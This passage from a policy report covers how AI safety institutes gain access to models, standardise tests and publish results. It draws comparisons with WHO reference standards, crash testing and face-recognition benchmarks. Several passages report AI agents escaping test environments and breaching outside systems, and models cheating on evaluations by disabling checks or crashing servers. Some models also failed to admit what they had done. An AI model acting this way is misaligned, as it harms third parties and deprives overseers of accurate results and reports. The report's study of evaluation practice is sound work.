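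The order sets a maximum of 30 days but no minimum, so a developer that lent the government a model for two days would still comply. The period also ends when the first trusted partners receive the model, which may be long before the public does. A draft in May allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm. Officials had reason to compromise because companies could decline to join the scheme.

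The order bars using this part of it to require a licence, permit or preclearance for AI models. The government keeps its powers under other laws, and Lutnick soon used one of them to impose export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Two weeks later he eased the controls on Mythos 5 for a list of trusted partners (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). Also in June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model at first to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the government's first request to an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* argued that if companies need official approval for their partner lists, the government controls who gets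 the best models, even if it calls the scheme optional.

The agencies had 60 days to design the voluntary framework and met the 1 August deadline. A White House official confirmed on 3 August that it was ready and that the administration would discuss it with companies the next day, but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the White House would not disclose who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The large developers had read it by September, but open-source developers had largely missed the preview, according to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*.

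Organisations on the left and right asked the White House to release the framework, in a letter reported in Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). CBS News found it still unpublished on 10 September. A month later, the Federation of American Scientists asked NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, so those criteria were still not public. The Federation also wanted government-funded research centres, such as those run by MITRE and Carnegie Mellon University, to act as independent assessors. While the framework is unpublished, developers outside the preview cannot prepare for it, and foreign institutes cannot adopt its methods or point out their faults.

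### The White House request of September 2026

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, but only to approved partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for giving selected organisations access to restricted models. The company did not give the UK institute the model to test. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The Financial Times reported that British officials feared a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies.

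Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, acknowledged the gap in a letter to a parliamentary committee. But he pointed to the test of GPT-6 Astra and wrote that the institute's "trusted relationships" let it test models that represented advances across the industry. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quoted the letter.

On 24 September Politico's Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK institute until the US government had tested them (summarised in Stan 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A senior official told Politico that the administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received them, and that it was making the request "because they're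 American companies". The official said the policy applied to every new frontier model. Bloomberg described it as a change of policy. The UK institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before release only weeks earlier, although the US government may have tested it first.

A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg the next day, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Publicly, the British government said only that the institute continued to work closely with the US government and with companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and that no country could tackle the risks alone. The news came at a bad time for Prime Minister Andy Burnham, who had met Trump in New York that week and used the trip to promote the institute as a leader in AI safety.

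The White House had asked for a delay, but a long enough delay can prevent the British from testing a model before release. If a company finishes a model 35 days before launch and the American review takes 30 days, the British have five days left. If the company finishes it only 30 days before launch, they have none unless it postpones the launch.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed the request. Spokespeople for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the report, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The Telegraph also wrote that Narayan himself had lobbied for the reversal, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. On 12 October Narayan confirmed that the institute was testing the latest generation of models. In a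 speech quoted in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, he said that Britain had worked for weeks with the US government and the developers "to retain access", and he mentioned talks at the United Nations and a gathering of AI developers that King Charles hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland.

The seventeen days between the Politico and Telegraph reports are not a reliable measure of how long the institute went without models. Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 since the start of September, and the White House may have made its request some time before Politico learned of it. The Indian Express noted that ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access. It is also unclear how much access returned, because the only model Narayan named was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, while the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic.

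The episode showed that the UK institute needs the goodwill of both a company and its home government. If each agreed nine times out of ten, independently of the other, the institute would get about 81% of the models it asked for. The institute has spent three years building good relations with developers, but these protect it only against refusals by the companies. Outsiders may not know who refused. Anthropic wrote that it was coordinating with the US government to give more partners access to Mythos 5.1, but it did not explain why it had left out the institute. The decision could have been the company's, the government's or a joint one.

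The American centre is in an easier position because the leading companies are based in its own country. But it depends on the same officials who influence Britain's access. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, whose office asked the companies to hold back models from Britain, was also among those who told CAISI to stop publishing its reports, according to the Wall Street Journal story that Gizmodo covered. Britain has no major developer of its own to bargain with, as Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company. When Bloomberg asked whether the new arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country reliant on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". A British law could require the companies to give access, but it would not bind the American government.

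### What an institute can test without consent

In February 2025 the UK government told Parliament that the institute would test models "wherever they come from, open or closed", according to Parallel Parliament (2025). How much testing it can do without a developer's help depends on how the developer distributes the model.

| System | Can an institute test it without consent? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
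| Open-weight model | Yes | Other people already have copies |
| Closed model on public sale | In part | Safeguards stay on, and the developer can see the questions |
| Closed model for chosen partners | No | The developer or its government chooses the partners |
| Unreleased model | No | The developer controls all access |
| Developer's internal systems | No | Outsiders may not know what exists |

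In some ways an open-weight model is easier to test than one that a developer lends. Evaluators can run it on their own machines for as long as they like, remove its safeguards with further training and ask questions that the developer never sees. Other laboratories can repeat the work on an identical copy, which makes these models useful for developing a shared test method. CAISI tested DeepSeek, a Chinese model, and found it weak in accuracy, security and cost efficiency, Nextgov/FCW reported. But an institute that finds a serious danger in an open-weight model can only warn people, because nobody can recall the copies.

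If a closed model is sold to the public, an institute can open an account like any other customer. It can then try to get round the safeguards, as criminals would, and publish what it finds. The company may notice the unusual questions and close the account or change the model before the institute finishes its tests.

Testing after release is also becoming a weaker substitute for early access, because developers no longer sell all their strongest models to the public. The UK institute had no way to use Mythos 5.1 for weeks after its official release. If companies and governments keep restricting the models that worry them most, the models institutes can test without consent will mainly be the less dangerous ones.

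Some of the worst incidents of 2026 happened while companies were testing or using AI agents themselves, so no test of a finished model would have covered them. IT Pro reported Anthropic's admission that agents had escaped from testing environments and breached other organisations' systems. An OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health data portal in June, but Australian officials disclosed the breach only in September, according to Channel NewsAsia's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. An institute that borrows a model for a few weeks before launch can learn what the model can do, but it does not see how well the company contained the model in the preceding months or what other models the company uses internally.

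### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators, who work inside the developer, could examine these internal systems. They could watch a model through training instead of receiving it at the end, and the company would not have to send its parameters anywhere. On 29 September 2026 six companies signed a White House accord, agreeing to place outside experts in their development process who could blow the whistle if something went wrong (Sanger, 2026, *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*). The idea comes from the inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency sends to nuclear sites. The accord is voluntary, and its single page also covers internal controls, audits and outside evaluation (Crowell & Moring, 2026, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*). Trump said the companies would be "policing each other".

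Even when a company lets outsiders examine its internal work, governments may not learn what they find. In October 2026 METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported on how far AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. The company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and called the findings serious, but it would not give British MPs the full text because the redacted passages could help other developers move faster. Byrne (2026), who chairs a committee that had offered to read the passages in confidence, replied in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that commercial sensitivity might justify withholding them from the public but not from the committee. Byrne gave the company until 11 December to provide a copy of the full text.

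Embedded evaluators also have the same conflict of interest as a credit-rating agency paid by the firms it rates. If the company chooses them and can remove them, they have a reason to be cautious about what they report.

Embedding evaluators at a company would not remove the influence of the company's home government either. The export controls of June 2026 applied to foreign nationals even inside the United States, and Lutnick's later letter had to specifically permit Anthropic's own foreign employees to use Mythos 5. A British evaluator working at the company would also have needed permission.

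An Australian parliamentary committee has suggested a way for countries to share the findings of evaluators embedded in AI laboratories. In its final report, which Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) summarised, the committee called for evaluators with "employee-like access" to a laboratory's systems and activities. It suggested that companies training models abroad could meet the proposed Australian requirements through the international network of AI safety institutes. Australia could then rely on an assessment that another country's institute carried out in California, if the company and the US government had given that institute access.

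## How one test method becomes the common method

Australia could rely on a test that another country's institute ran in California only if it trusted that institute's methods. An institute can earn that trust by making its method the common one. It builds a test, publishes the software or guidelines behind it, and hopes other laboratories reuse them. If enough do, their results become comparable, and a laboratory that still uses its own method has to explain why its figures differ.

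Most of the process by which a test method becomes common takes no legal power. An institute can develop a test on open-weight models and publish the method without a developer's permission. Other laboratories reuse the method because it saves them work. Comparable results are harder to get, because the laboratories have to run the test in the same way and developers have to let them run it on closed models. Even then, someone with authority over the product has to decide which result is acceptable.

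### How the WHO made antibody tests comparable

The World Health Organization (WHO) takes a similar approach to vaccines, hormones and other biological products. Laboratories often have to measure a product's strength by its effect on cells or animals, because they cannot determine it by weight. Two competent laboratories can get very different numbers from the same sample.

In 2020, laboratories were measuring antibodies against the new coronavirus on many different scales. Britain's National Institute for Biological Standards and Control pooled plasma from eleven people who had recovered from covid and freeze-dried it in glass ampoules so that it would stay stable for years. In a joint study, 44 laboratories in 15 countries tested the plasma alongside other samples, using their own methods. Their results agreed much better when they expressed each as a ratio to the pooled plasma.

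In December 2020 a WHO expert committee adopted the plasma as the international standard. It assigned each ampoule 250 international units of neutralising activity, the ability to stop the virus infecting cells. The number was arbitrary, but it gave everyone the same scale. Dissolving the contents in a quarter of a millilitre of water gives 1,000 units per millilitre. Suppose two laboratories dilute samples until they no longer block the virus, and record how far they could go:

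| | Laboratory A | Laboratory B |
|---|---|---|
| WHO plasma, 1,000 units per millilitre | 640-fold | 160-fold |
| Patient's sample | 320-fold | 80-fold |
| Patient's sample in international units | 500 | 500 |

The two laboratories' raw figures for the patient differ by a factor of four. But both find the sample half as strong as the WHO plasma, so both report 500 units, and neither has to change its method. When the ampoules of plasma run low, laboratories calibrate a new batch against the old one, so the unit stays in use after the original material is gone.

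Manufacturers adopt the WHO's units partly so that they can compare their products with other companies' and use the same figures in many countries. They also do so because regulators use the units. The European Pharmacopoeia, for instance, requires at least 40 international units in a dose of full-strength tetanus vaccine. The WHO supplies the unit, and European law makes the minimum binding. The WHO's units have therefore succeeded partly because other bodies can legally require their use.

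An open-weight model could partly serve the purpose of an ampoule of reference plasma, since every laboratory can run an identical copy. A laboratory whose copy got an unusual score would know that something was wrong with its equipment or settings. But the WHO's calculation assumes that a sample behaves like a stronger or weaker dilution of the reference plasma. AI models do not differ this simply, because one may be better than another at biology and worse at hacking. AI institutes therefore have to persuade laboratories to use the same questions, settings and scoring.

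### Why other evaluators adopted Inspect

The UK institute released its testing software, Inspect, in May 2024. The UK government presented it as a way to strengthen safety testing worldwide in its announcement, *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform*. An evaluator writes a script that sets out the tasks, how the model should attempt them and how its answers are scored. In one of the institute's examples, the same script runs on an OpenAI model and then on an Anthropic one, and the evaluator changes only the model's name and access key. Inspect keeps a detailed log of each run, so another laboratory can check how the model reached its score.

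Two of the best-known independent evaluators gave up their own tools for Inspect. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, had run tens of thousands of test samples on an in-house system. After a three-month trial, it decided to build all its new tests on Inspect. *Apollo is adopting Inspect* gives avoiding duplicated effort as one reason. METR moved from its own tool, Vivaria, and recommended Inspect for new projects. Both organisations already had software that worked, so their decision to switch is good evidence that they found Inspect better. Other governments' evaluators also use it, according to AISI, and more than 240 people have contributed to the code.

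As in the game where two developers gain by choosing the same reporting format, each new user makes Inspect more useful to the others, because they can exchange tests and share the work of fixing faults. A companion library, Inspect Evals, offers more than 200 ready-made tests, and its users include METR, the RAND research organisation and the American centre. But Arcadia Impact, which runs the library, had to seek $50,000 from donors to keep it going while it looked for longer-term funding.

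Laboratories that share software may still use different methods. One might let a model work on a hacking task for an hour and another for a day. AISI found that raising the usual limits on computing power changes both the measured ability of AI agents and the apparent speed of progress. Running the tests safely is also difficult. In 2026 the institute disclosed that AI agents in one of its routine cyber evaluations had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Its *Engineering Playbook*, published that June, explains how to write tests, isolate them and control access to models.

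### Guidelines for running a test

In January 2026 CAISI published a draft of NIST AI 800-2, a set of voluntary practices for automated benchmarks. In these tests, software gives a model a fixed list of questions or tasks and grades the answers. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the draft until the end of March. Smith reported in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark* (2026) that one central recommendation is for evaluators to first write down what they want to measure and how they will use the result.

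Suppose a bank asks whether a model is "good at hacking". An evaluator following this practice would narrow the question to, for example, how often the model, working alone for two hours, can break into a web server with a known flaw. The evaluator would also record the purpose of the test, such as deciding whether the bank's staff can use the model without supervision. A quiz on security terms would be a poor choice, because a model may know the terms without being able to break in. Even a high score on a suitable test would not show whether the model can trick employees into revealing passwords, because the narrower question doesn't cover that.

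NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark, from "generalized accuracy", its accuracy on the much larger set of similar questions that somebody could have asked. Evaluators often report one figure without explaining which they mean.

If a model always gets the same 160 questions right and the same 40 wrong on a 200-question benchmark, its benchmark accuracy is exactly 80%, but its generalized accuracy is uncertain because the 200 questions are only a sample of possible questions. A common way to estimate the standard error is to divide the standard deviation of the question scores, here 0.4, by the square root of 200, which gives about 2.8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is then roughly 74.5% to 85.5%.

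Suppose a rival model scores 83%. It gets 18 questions right that the first model missed, but misses 12 that the first model got right. The rival is better on this benchmark, but if the two models were equally good at the subject, each of those 30 questions would be like a coin toss, and one model or the other would win at least 18 of them about 36% of the time. NIST analysed results from 22 models and noted that two models may differ significantly on a benchmark without differing significantly on the wider set of questions. A buyer who chose the rival for its higher score might not get a model that is better at the subject.

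### What ten governments agreed

In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government institutes, completed its first agreed guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The network's members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The guidance is for independent evaluators who use existing tests, and it builds on the draft of AI 800-2.

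One of its rules addresses the common mistake of reporting a model's best score after trying many wordings of a task. Evaluators often try different wordings to find out what a model can do at its best, but some will score higher than others by luck. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 prompts on the same 100 questions, and the model's true success rate with each prompt is 50%. If the scores vary independently, the best of the 20 will typically be about 59%, which overstates the model's ability by nine points.

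The network therefore recommends dividing the questions into three sets. With 200 questions, an evaluator might use 4 to explore the model, 150 to choose the prompt and settings, and the other 46 for the final score. Luck in the earlier rounds cannot inflate that score, because the evaluator did not use the last 46 questions to choose the prompt. Using fewer questions does make the score less precise. A score of 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points on 46 questions, compared with 7 points on all 200. The network calls its proportions a rule of thumb and notes that evaluators with very large sets of questions can use a smaller share for tuning.

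The members reached agreement much faster than formal standards committees usually do. They met in San Diego in December 2025 and, with the UK coordinating, finished the text in time for a meeting in Seoul seven months later. *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models*, from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, has since presented the guidance to Australian organisations. An American draft has thus influenced advice in other countries, though no one has to follow it. NIST (2026) wrote that the San Diego consensus reflected much of CAISI's work, and that CAISI would continue to advocate for American interests in the network.

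The members agreed on the easier part of the subject. Their guidance doesn't cover how to interpret results, attempts to break a model's safeguards, or tests of what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. It refers evaluators elsewhere for most of the problems specific to AI agents. It also excludes "uplift" studies, which measure how much better people perform a task with AI than with an alternative such as an internet search. The guidance therefore leaves out much of what governments most want to know about dangerous models.

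The American centre has started work on evaluating uplift. NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft of SP 2400-801, *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* ("SI" is the Trump administration's term for AI). In a simple study, 100 beginners might attempt a harmless laboratory task that resembles a step in making a weapon, half with only internet search and half with a model as well. If 5 people in the first group and 15 in the second succeeded, the uplift would be 20 percentage points. Another laboratory could get a different result by recruiting biology students or allowing more time, so a common method would be valuable, though governments would still have to decide whether 20 points is too much.

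### Cheating, leaked questions and outdated tests

A common method can spread a common error if models can score well without the ability the test is meant to measure. Hamin and Edelman, writing for CAISI in 2025, searched the logs of its past evaluations for cheating. On one set of software tasks, some models disabled the checks on their own code. On an in-house cyber test, models were supposed to exploit a specific flaw, but some crashed the server by flooding it with requests. The grading software counted this as success, and these false successes made up at least 4.8% of the logs. If a model could solve 20% of the tasks without cheating, false successes at that rate would raise its score to almost 25%.

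The UK institute looked for attempted as well as successful cheating in its cyber tests, and every model it checked had tried to cheat in some of them, according to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. During one task that the institute had accidentally made impossible, the model tried to break into the institute's testing systems from a service on the open internet. Asking models afterwards was not a reliable check, since they did not consistently admit what they had done. The institute reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes and believes that no undetected cheating affects its results. But this review takes time, and it may become less effective as models get better at hiding what they do.

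Different rules about what a model may do also make scores hard to compare. NIST reported that when the testing company Scale AI blocked access to a website hosting many benchmarks, scores fell by about 15%. Two laboratories could run the same test honestly and get different scores because only one had blocked the site. Hamin and Edelman recommend that each benchmark come with standard rules on what an agent may use. An institute can write such rules without legal powers, and evaluators have little reason to resist them.

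Leaked questions are a more difficult problem. If an institute publishes its questions, other laboratories can easily reuse them, but the questions may end up in the data that developers use to train models. The WHO does not face this problem, because a vaccine cannot be trained on the contents of an ampoule. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance on Blind Test* describes a NIST programme, launched in July 2026, that keeps its test data from developers. The programme began with quantum science, genomics and public-safety video. Secrecy protects the scores, but it prevents other laboratories from checking the questions or running the test themselves.

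Tests also become too easy. Early in 2026 the UK institute reported how seven models had performed on two simulated networks it had built to test long cyberattacks. By early May, two models had completed one of its attack simulations from start to finish. Once several models can do that, the simulation no longer shows which is more dangerous. A WHO standard can last for decades, but an AI institute has to replace its hardest tests within months and persuade everyone to adopt the new ones. Its guidelines should last longer, because evaluators will still need to define what they are measuring and keep their final questions separate, whichever test they use.

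### Whether developers have changed their own testing

OpenAI and Anthropic have complained that the British and American institutes test models differently, according to the business magazine Raconteur. The magazine quoted neither company, so the exact objection is unclear. But the complaint makes commercial sense, since a developer facing two sets of tests pays for preparation twice and may get conflicting results.

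The institutes have tried to reduce these differences. The British and American institutes tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI together in late 2024, and assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3 together in July 2026. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes the wider network's joint exercise on AI agents, which covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. The exercise was a step towards the kind of study the WHO uses, in which many laboratories examine the same samples. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), by contrast, sets out a four-stage process by which each organisation designs an assessment to suit its own needs. This may serve a hospital or a bank well, but two organisations could follow the process faithfully and still get results that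 can't be compared.

There is much less evidence that the large developers have changed how they test their own models. AISI's account of Inspect's users mentions companies in general and names the evaluators Apollo and METR, but no major AI developer. Some developers may use the software internally without saying so. Outside evaluators do use it to test developers' models, since METR, which has evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, describes Inspect as "absolutely central" to its evaluations.

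Similarities between developers' methods and official guidelines would not prove that the institutes had influenced the companies. CAISI based AI 800-2 partly on its work with leading American AI organisations, so it may have written down what they were already doing. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report on testing for dangerous abilities by the companies' own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, also sets out emerging industry practices. Better evidence would be a developer replacing an in-house method with an institute's, especially if its scores got worse as a result. No developer is publicly known to have done this.

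The UK institute now wants to influence how companies develop models, as well as how evaluators test them. In October 2026 it published which technical practices it thinks developers most urgently need, and said it would work with industry to produce them.

### The standards promised for the G20

On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs that humans must always keep control of AI systems. He wants the G20 group of large economies to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at the summit Britain hosts in November 2027. 10 Downing Street promised in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that the UK institute would publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 met in Miami in December 2026. The standards had not appeared by the start of December, when IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* still described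 them as expected.

Britain kept an earlier promise of this kind. In April the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said the UK would publish best practice on evaluation in July, as Reuters reported in *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026), and the network's guidance appeared that month. But that document went to institutes that had spent months discussing it, whereas the G20 includes China and Russia, which do not belong to the network. Plans also differ over who should lead. CEPA noted that Sam Altman of OpenAI had called for a standards forum led by the United States, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had supported an American standards body.

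The Miami meeting will also consider the Carolina Principles, non-binding American guidelines that G20 ministers have already endorsed. Business Standard reported in *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech* that the principles urge governments to work closely with companies on vetting new technology and to avoid creating new regulators for AI. A British proposal on how to test models would fit these principles fairly easily, but a requirement that developers stop when a model reaches a certain result would need somebody to enforce it, and the principles discourage governments from creating a new body for that.

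## How published results change products

A test can change a product even without a pass mark. The tester measures competing products the same way and publishes each result under the maker's name. Journalists report who did badly, some customers buy from a rival, and makers redesign their products to score better next time. Unlike the developers in the disclosure model, the makers do not decide whether buyers see the result.

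Two crash-testing bodies have influenced car design for decades by publishing test results, though they have no power to compel carmakers. NIST runs a similar programme for face recognition software, though developers can choose not to take part. The AI institutes also publish results, but often without naming the company whose model they tested.

### How the crash-testers work

The members of Euro NCAP, the European New Car Assessment Programme, are European governments, motoring clubs, consumer organisations and insurance bodies. It is not a government agency or part of the car industry. Before it published its first results in February 1997, carmakers only had to pass basic legal crash tests, and the public never saw the results of those tests, according to Global NCAP's *Euro NCAP Marks 20th Anniversary Of Life-Saving Crash Tests* (2017).

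Euro NCAP's first round of crash tests covered seven small cars, which could earn up to four stars. The Ford Fiesta and Volkswagen Polo got three, four other models got two, and the Rover 100 got one. Leading manufacturers protested that the tests were too severe for any car to earn four stars, but Volvo's S40 did so five months later. Rover soon withdrew the 100 from sale because its result had put off so many people, according to What Car?'s *The history of Euro NCAP crash tests*.

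Under Euro NCAP's *Vehicle Selection, Specification, Testing and Retesting Protocol* (2025), a member, a manufacturer or an outside organisation can nominate a car and must then pay for its tests. Carmakers therefore often pay for their own ratings, as bond issuers do, but have less control over the outcome. Euro NCAP decides whether the test cars come from a dealer, a factory or a random draw from production. It tests the best-selling version with only the safety equipment that is standard across Europe. The sponsor normally picks the laboratory, but no make can use the same one more than three times in a row.

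A carmaker gains little by refusing to cooperate, because a Euro NCAP member can nominate its car anyway. If the maker then doesn't supply technical data, the car scores nothing for that part of the assessment. About 90% of new cars sold have a valid rating, according to Euro NCAP's *Car safety testing*. Cars can now earn up to five stars, based on how well they protect occupants and pedestrians, their technology for avoiding crashes, and how easily rescuers can reach people afterwards. Euro NCAP raises its requirements every three years. By 2017 the programme had spent more than €160 million on over 630 ratings, or about €250,000 each, not counting the cars.

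In the United States, insurers support similar work by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which three insurance associations founded in 1959. Insurers have a commercial reason to want safer cars because they pay for injuries. IIHS buys the cars it tests from dealers. A manufacturer that asks for a test outside the normal schedule reimburses IIHS for the car.

IIHS rates cars as good, acceptable, marginal or poor. In frontal tests, its engineers measure how far the crash pushes the car's structure into the cabin, and sensors in the dummy record the forces on its body. The engineers also judge how well the belts and airbags controlled the dummy's movement. Greasepaint on its head and knees shows what they hit.

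### The small-overlap test of 2012

By 2012, nearly every new car earned a good rating in the older IIHS frontal test, in which 40% of the car's width hits a barrier. But drivers of good-rated cars were still dying in frontal crashes. In about a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured them, only the outer edge of the car's front hit something, such as a tree or another car. This kind of impact largely misses the structures that absorb crash energy, so IIHS designed a test in which a car travelling at 40 miles per hour hits a rigid barrier with only 25% of its width, on the driver's side.

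IIHS released the first results on 14 August 2012, for 11 midsize luxury and near-luxury cars. It rated the Acura TL and Volvo S60 good, the Infiniti G acceptable, and four cars, including the BMW 3 series, marginal. It rated the Mercedes C-Class, the Audi A4 and two Lexus models poor (Insurance Journal, 2012).

The results featured in 2,550 American broadcasts. IIHS commissioned interviews with 206 of Volvo's 314 American dealerships (Cicchino, 2012, *Survey of Volvo Dealers about Effects of Small Overlap Frontal Crash Test*). Half the dealers had noticed no change in interest in the S60, and 49% had noticed an increase. The 158 dealerships that supplied sales figures sold 376 S60s in the week after the announcement week, 41% more than in the week before it.

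The 41% figure probably overstates the effect, because sales were slow in the week before the announcement. At the 156 dealers with four weeks of figures, S60 sales rose by only 16%, from 317 in the week starting 29 July to 369 in the week after the announcement week. Their total Volvo sales fell from 1,046 to 944 over the same period, so the S60's share rose from 30% to 39%. This suggests the rating probably helped the car, though some of its buyers may have switched from other Volvos.

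Manufacturers responded even though a poor rating carried no legal penalty. At first, only about 10% of the vehicles IIHS tested earned a good rating, and 40% were rated poor. By June 2016, 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 models, and nearly three-quarters of those models then earned a good rating. By 2023, virtually every vehicle tested earned a good rating, according to IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023).

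Better ratings matter only if the vehicles that earn them protect people better on the road. *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk* (Teoh and Monfort, 2023) compared how often drivers died in police-reported frontal crashes, adjusting for driver age and sex, vehicle type and weight, and the number of vehicles involved. Drivers of good-rated vehicles were 12% less likely to die than drivers of poor-rated ones. The reduction was 11% for acceptable vehicles and 5% for marginal ones, though the 5% figure was not statistically significant. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from reaching an acceptable rating.

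American crash records do not identify small-overlap crashes, so the study covered all frontal crashes. If small-overlap crashes cause a quarter of the deaths and the new designs help only in those crashes, a 12% reduction overall would mean a 48% reduction in the crashes the test imitates. But part of the 12% may have other causes. Cautious people may be more likely to choose a good-rated car, and newer cars may be safer in other ways.

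European evidence is similar. *Developments in car crash safety*, by Kullgren, Axelsson and colleagues, analysed about 202,000 two-car crashes reported to the Swedish police and nearly 58,000 injuries reported by emergency care centres. The risk of fatal injury was 40% lower (±16 percentage points) in cars with five Euro NCAP stars than in cars with two, and the risk of permanent impairment was 42% lower.

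### Designing for the test

Manufacturers improved the side of the car that IIHS tested. In 2016 IIHS crashed seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings, this time on the passenger's side. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reported that only the Hyundai Tucson would have earned a good rating on the passenger's side too. Three would have been rated acceptable, two marginal and one, the Toyota RAV4, poor. The barrier pushed the RAV4's structure up to 13 inches further into the cabin on the passenger's side than on the driver's. Toyota had reinforced the driver's side and left the passenger's side unchanged, according to IIHS's *Small overlap front*.

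IIHS was partly responsible, because it had encouraged manufacturers to deal with the driver's side first if that let them improve more models quickly. Mays reported for Cars.com that before the 2016 tests, IIHS had considered choosing which side to test at random, as it did in its roof-strength tests. Instead, it introduced separate passenger-side ratings in 2017, and most vehicles now earn good ratings on that side too.

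Two of the SUVs also took the older 40% test on the passenger's side, and both did well. Becky Mueller, an IIHS engineer, explained that manufacturers sell many of these models worldwide, and countries that drive on the left run that test on the other side. No other organisation ran the small-overlap test, so a manufacturer could do well on it by strengthening only one side.

If AI institutes adopted identical tests, a developer could prepare for that one set of questions and ignore everything else. Institutes could avoid this by agreeing on how to run and score a test while each keeps some questions of its own.

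### A test that developers enter by choice

NIST's Face Recognition Vendor Test depends on developers to submit their algorithms. IIHS can buy a car without asking its maker, but NIST cannot get unreleased software that way. NIST runs the algorithms on photographs from government files and publishes the results for each one.

In December 2019, NIST published *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), which compared error rates across demographic groups. NIST tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The images were police mugshots, photographs from visa and immigration applications, and pictures taken at American border crossings.

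A false positive is a match between photographs of two different people, and a false negative is a failure to match two photographs of the same person. False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3. In the immigration application photographs, false positives were most common for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common for people from Eastern Europe. They were also more common for women than for men.

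A difference of that size could matter a great deal at a passport gate. If the software wrongly accepted 1 impostor in 10,000 from one group and 1 in 100 from another, a gate facing 10,000 impostors from each group would admit about 1 from the first and 100 from the second. When police search a database for a suspect's face, a false positive can lead to a false accusation. *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition* (Price, 2019) reports that false positives were more common for African American women in a search of 1.6 million FBI mugshots.

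NIST's results varied so much between face recognition algorithms that an industry average would have been little use to a buyer. Several algorithms developed in China had low false positive rates for East Asian faces, and some highly accurate database-search algorithms showed no detectable differences in false positives between groups. NIST published more than 1,200 pages of charts with results for each algorithm, so a police force could look up its supplier. The summary counted the developers that took part but did not list those that stayed out, so a buyer would have to work out who was absent and guess why.

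Another weakness of voluntary submission is that the algorithms were prototypes, and developers did not have to sell the same versions. Euro NCAP demands a new test, at the manufacturer's expense, if it finds prototype parts in a car. Grother and colleagues could only advise organisations to know which algorithm they use and, ideally, to measure its accuracy on their own images.

NIST has continued the work in *FRTE Demographics*, which includes a table of error rates by age, sex and race, last updated in March 2025. Buyers can use the table to compare suppliers, but a falling error rate would not by itself show that publishing the results had made developers improve.

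The industry has used the 2019 results to defend itself. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* pointed out that six suppliers had no detectable differences in false positives, and argued that bias was therefore not inherent in the technology. The association has an interest in that conclusion, but NIST's findings support it. The findings also show that most of the algorithms had large differences, so a careless buyer could easily choose one that did.

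### Naming Chinese models

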